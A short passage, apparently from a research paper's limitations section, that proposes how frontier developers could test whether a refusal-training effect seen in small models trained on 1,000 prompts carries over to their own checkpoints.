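Frontier developers also use far more varied safety data and combine refusal training with training on many other tasks, so their models may reach the ceiling differently from a model trained on 1,000 prompts. Developers could test this most directly by continuing only the refusal part of training on their own checkpoints. Testing even one model with one method and the harmless-only control would show whether the effect has the same direction as in the small models.
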